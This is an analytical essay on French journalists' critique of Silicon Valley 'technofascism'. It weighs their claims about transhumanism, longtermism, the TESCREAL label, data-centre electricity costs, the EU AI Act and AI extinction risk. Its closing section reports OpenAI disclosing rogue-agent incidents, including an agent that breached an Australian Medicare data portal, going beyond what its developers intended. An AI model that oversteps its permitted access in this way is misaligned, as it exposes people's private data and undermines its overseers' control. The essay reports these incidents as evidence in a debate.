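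According to Pajot (2025) in *Le solutionnisme technologique*, the wider elite does share technosolutionism, the belief that every social problem has a technical and entrepreneurial fix. His list of believers ranges from Thiel to Bill Gates, but he would apply "techno-fascist" to only some of Silicon Valley. The belief also suits the believers' business interests, since it turns public problems into markets.

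A critic on the left thinks even this puts too much weight on what the billionaires believe. Points d'ancrage's *Au-delà de Thiel & Musk, comprendre le techno-fascisme comme processus structurel* (2025), a blog review of *Apocalypse Nerds* and another book, argues that Musk and Thiel are products of a capitalism that turns everything into units to compute and trade, and that blaming them lets respectable banks and insurers, which use similar systems, pose as the alternative. The review is right that replacing a few men would leave the systems in place. But structure alone can't explain why Thiel paid for Vance's campaign while Bezos merely went to dinner at the White House.

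Musk is the strongest example of someone acting from conviction rather than business interest. Barrett estimates that he spent at least $291 million on Trump and allied candidates in 2024, which could have been a business investment. His support for the far-right AfD in Germany is harder to explain that way, because it angered customers. Tesla's European sales fell by roughly a quarter in 2025, though Chinese competition also hurt them. Although Musk quarrelled publicly with Trump that year, in September 2026 he was expected to spend another $100 million on the Republicans' midterm campaign. Hadjadji and Tesquet also claim that technology money, above all crypto money, was decisive in Trump's re-election. That claim is weaker, because the main crypto fund, Fairshake, spent on congressional races and supported candidates of both parties.

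The midterms then tested Missika's prediction. Toscano reports that after the Democrats' victory, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Politico "I've been a Democrat my whole life" and called his company's products "essentially progressive". In January, Tesquet had described Karp as a "second bad cop" rather than a moderating influence on Thiel, so someone close to the core of the supposed movement was adapting. Karp and Palantir had given money to Democrats before, however, so this was not a complete reversal. Toscano expects the company to go on winning over centrists. If Palantir keeps its immigration contracts under a Democratic president, Tesquet's warning about dependence on its software will look well founded, but fascism will be a poor explanation for that dependence.

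## What do they say about AI, transhumanism and longtermism?

Hadjadji and Tesquet describe transhumanism as a promise of salvation by machine for a small elite. They want critics of AI to concentrate on the material questions of who owns it, what it consumes and who pays for it. Their January 2026 interview doesn't discuss longtermism, effective altruism or the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Other writers have developed the criticism of those ideas, and parts of it have become less convincing as AI has improved.

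### Salvation by machine

In the interview, Hadjadji and Tesquet say that the "aristocracy of techno-capital" combines libertarianism with a transhumanist wish to overcome every limit on the mind, the body and life on Earth. Its members hope to upload their brains into machines, found colonies in space and avoid death. The two journalists think these hopes come from revulsion, because both flesh and the Earth are perishable. When an interviewer remarked that this future was being offered to a hundred thousand people, they agreed that it was for an elite and called it deeply aristocratic.

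Rich people do fund this kind of research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. But transhumanist philosophers don't generally say that only an elite should benefit. In *Transhumanist Values*, Nick Bostrom makes wide access a condition of the project. So the charge of elitism is more accurate as a prediction about who would get the technology first than as a description of the doctrine.

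The complaint about bodily limits is also too broad, since doctors try to overcome such limits every day. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of children reached the age of 15, and that premature babies and people on ventilators now depend on technology to survive. Someone can accept all of that and still object to mind uploading, but they need a reason specific to uploading.

Tesquet traces these ideas to the homogeneous, protected surroundings in which these investors and executives live. Cut off from ordinary life, he says, they come to see humanity as a problem to solve. Midlane (2025) also emphasises the pessimism behind the industry's grand plans in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, an interview for the British magazine Tribune. Verdier, citing the philosopher Anne Alombert, added that people who want to improve human beings reduce them to a sort of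 computer with no emotional or symbolic life.

Hadjadji and Tesquet also see a conflict with the religious right. They say technofascism got a cool reception at a recent National Conservatism conference, because salvation through AI competes with a worldview founded on God, revelation and moral order. The two camps can ally tactically, but they mean different things by transcendence. There is good evidence for the conflict. Senator Josh Hawley told the September 2025 conference that Americanism and the transhumanist revolution could not coexist, and Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* has a "transhumanism editor" who campaigns against transhumanism.

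Some individuals hold both views, however. Thiel is a Christian who told the New York Times in June 2025 that transhumanism doesn't go far enough, because it changes the body and leaves the soul alone. Tesquet cites Katherine Boyle, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who by his account presents venture capital as a way to bring about the kingdom of God. In his book for La Fabrique, Régnauld sees no paradox in such combinations. He borrows the term "reactionary modernism" from the historian Jeffrey Herf, who used it for German thinkers who embraced modern technology and rejected the Enlightenment. If Régnauld is right, the religious and technological wings may get along for longer than their theological differences suggest.

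### Longtermism, and a quarrel inside Silicon Valley

There is no readily available statement by Tesquet, Hadjadji or Télérama on longtermism, effective altruism or human extinction from AI, though the book or the magazine's archive may contain one. The description of their Trench Tech episode mentions the "accelerationism" of the elites (the wish to speed up technology), but none of those three subjects.

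Nor can a reader work out their view of longtermism from their view of Thiel and Andreessen, because several of the people they criticise are hostile to those who warn about AI:

- Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Tesquet cites, lists "existential risk" among the ideas it opposes.
- In leaked recordings of his lectures on the Antichrist, Thiel gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, as examples of the type.
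- David Sacks accused the AI company Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win favourable regulation.

Musk is the main exception. In 2022 he called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

### The TESCREAL critique

The nearest developed critique comes from the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, a community founded by Yudkowsky, try to reason better, and effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

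Torres and Gebru's argument, which they set out at length in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), goes roughly like this:

1. The seven movements share founders, members and funders, and they inherit ideas from twentieth-century eugenics.
2. They look forward to a vast future population of enhanced or digital beings.
3. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is supposed to make that future possible, which is why companies race to build it.
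4. Beside a future that large, harm to people alive today seems small.

In *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, an interview with the American magazine Jacobin, Torres goes further and attributes "human extinctionist preferences" to many Silicon Valley leaders, because they would welcome digital successors to biological people. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel in the same June 2025 interview whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated before saying yes, which gives this charge some support.

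The fourth step rests on simple arithmetic. In 2013 Bostrom took a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives on Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then save an expected 10<sup>8</sup> (a hundred million) lives. Bostrom compared this to saving a million people a hundred times over. Anyone who acted on this calculation alone could justify neglecting almost any present suffering for a tiny reduction in risk.

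Crary (2026) connects this reasoning to the industry's interests in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*. She calls longtermism an ideological instrument that presents AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project and encourages people to play down AI's environmental damage. Her examples include Musk's remark that his businesses "are philanthropy".

Hadjadji and Tesquet don't use the acronym TESCREAL in the interview, but they raise some of the same themes, including eugenics, which they see in Silicon Valley's interest in made-to-measure children. Torres and Gebru trace the technology right through transhumanism, while Hadjadji and Tesquet start from paleolibertarianism and European opponents of the French Revolution such as Joseph de Maistre. The second history fits Yarvin well but has little to do with effective altruists.

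### Does the label group the right people?

Brennan mainly objects that TESCREAL treats people who argue with one another as if they shared a creed. Yudkowsky thinks AI built with current knowledge would wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite pause. Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Brennan accepts that they share some assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan also accepts that the label can help outsiders notice these assumptions. But American Republicans and Democrats share assumptions too, and nobody would use those to predict how a politician votes.

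Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two men want to stop OpenAI and Google DeepMind from building superintelligence, so a critique of the companies' ideology ends up aimed at some of their fiercest opponents. Truthdig objects that they would accept military action that risks nuclear war. Brennan replies that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and that it's hard to see how anyone would enforce one without some threat of force.

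Longtermists state their position more modestly than their critics do. getAbstract's *Three Sentences That Could Change the World* quotes MacAskill's summary, which begins: "Future people count. There could be a lot of them." The third sentence, that we can make their lives better, is the most open to doubt, since it's hard to know what an action today will do in a thousand years. In practice, Brennan notes, large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people. Most longtermists also regard arguments that rest on minuscule probabilities as a paradox to solve rather than as advice to follow.

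Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. That is right only if the risk is large. *« Nous sommes vraiment convaincus que l'IA pourrait exterminer toute l'humanité »* (2026), an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI exterminating humanity within ten years was above 10%. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million expected deaths, which would matter with or without longtermism. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be eight people, and only the huge future population could make AI risk a priority.

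AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, rejects longtermism but takes long-term AI risks seriously. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) rejects AGI as the sole focus and argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

### Owners, data centres and electricity bills

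Hadjadji and Tesquet respond to this metaphysics by trying to "lift the veil" and look at what the industry will leave behind: ever larger data centres, unlimited extraction of resources and privatised infrastructure. They say that a handful of companies produce most AI and that the left has been too timid in opposing them. They think some Marxists were wrong to expect technology to emancipate people, at least under present conditions.

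*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) illustrates this concentration with a Bloomberg count of future commitments by just five companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so the companies won't spend it all soon, but no university or public laboratory has anything comparable.

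Tesquet thinks Thiel's investment in uranium enrichment belongs to a fantasy of unlimited energy for endless growth, in which small reactors or even nuclear fusion supply the AI industry. Technology companies have signed contracts for nuclear power, including Microsoft's 2024 deal to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. But a company that needs steady electricity has reason to sign such a contract whether or not it believes in endless growth.

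The two journalists also claim that when a data centre opens in the United States, electricity prices rise and private individuals bear the cost. This is true in some places but not as a general rule. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) compared American states between 2019 and 2024 and found that growth in electricity demand tended to *reduce* average retail prices. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so adding a large customer can spread it over more sales.

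This stops working when supply is short. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. A higher demand forecast raises the price every plant receives, and suppliers pass the cost on to customers, including those who use no more electricity than before. PJM's independent market monitor calculated in June 2025 that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of one auction. Regulators can shift some costs back. Ohio, for example, now makes new data centres served by one large utility pay for most of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it.

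France has more room, because it exported about 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported in 2024. But the queue is growing quickly. Technomedia's *La semaine IA. La bataille du contrôle humain* (2026) reports figures from the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate. The combined capacity of data centres with a right to connect to the French grid rose from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 21 gigawatts in October 2026. The think tank's two trend scenarios lead to consumption of 69 or 117 terawatt-hours, which would take up most of that export surplus or exceed it. However, developers may never use some of the capacity they have a right to connect.

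Verdier, a former French ambassador for digital affairs, disagreed with the two journalists, saying the problem was AI's owners and their agenda rather than the technology. He said societies could have chosen open-source models, public research and public infrastructure. France has tried this. More than a thousand researchers helped to create BLOOM, an open language model trained on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022, but private models soon far outperformed it. Hadjadji and Tesquet replied that nobody was going to stop public researchers or local AI projects, so their disagreement with Verdier is fairly small.

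Ownership can't be the whole problem, though, because a data centre uses as much electricity under a public owner as under a private one. La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a later exchange in which Verdier took part, discusses what technologies do to people's minds, a question philosophers have asked since the spread of alphabetic writing. A chatbot could make culture more uniform whoever owned it.

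### Is the EU's AI Act nearly harmless?

Regulation is the other obvious way to restrain the owners. The interview describes the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as unused and "rendered almost harmless". By contrast, the European Commission had used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to fine Musk's network X €120 million in December 2025.

In January 2026 the AI Act had indeed produced nothing like that fine, but this was partly a matter of timing. Its bans on practices such as social scoring, and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, had applied since February 2025. Makers of general-purpose models had been under legal duties since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models had to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. But the Commission was not due to gain the power to fine these companies, by up to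 3% of worldwide turnover, until August 2026.

The claim is stronger for the kinds of surveillance Tesquet covers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. These systems include many used in policing, migration and hiring. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. "Almost harmless" is therefore too sweeping for the law as a whole, but the law would have had little effect on a company selling to a security service.

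### How the critique fares in 2026

Some of these criticisms depend on AI being less useful than its makers say. Hadjadji and Tesquet call AI an economy "in a closed circuit", which suggests that the companies are mostly doing business with one another. But there is real demand from outside the industry. More than a billion people use AI, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The spending may still prove excessive, and it has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web.

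The idea that extinction warnings are mainly hype has held up less well. Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, a column for the French media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, treats that September's warnings as a media panic that delights the industry. Fear can advertise a product's power, but Hubinger was responding to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who said that senior people at the laboratories voiced their fears in private and softened them in public. If Coxon is right, the companies have been understating their worries. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" to humanity, as Imperatrice (2026) reported in *Avant son entrée en Bourse, Anthropic alerte sur les « risques catastrophiques »*. A prospectus is an odd place for marketing, though the warning doesn't show that the danger is great, because companies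 have legal reasons to list every serious risk there.

What AI systems have done is better evidence. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. These incidents show that agents can go beyond what their developers intended, and a person can worry about that without holding any view about digital descendants or the value of future people. The incidents are far less serious than extinction, and they don't support any particular probability of it. *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (Numerama, 2026) examines five extinction scenarios and suggests that the most credible danger may instead be unemployment, disinformation and social division. Those harms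 also get worse as AI becomes more capable.

AI's progress strengthens the argument about ownership most, since controlling a system that can do a skilled person's work is worth far more than controlling an overrated chatbot. Electricity costs are a problem either way. If AI succeeds, data centres will compete with households for power, and if it disappoints, other customers may have to pay for grid connections that nobody needs. The Medicare breach supports both sides of the argument with Verdier. A public owner would also have had to keep the agent within its instructions. But the Australian government learned of the breach only in September, three months after it happened, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).
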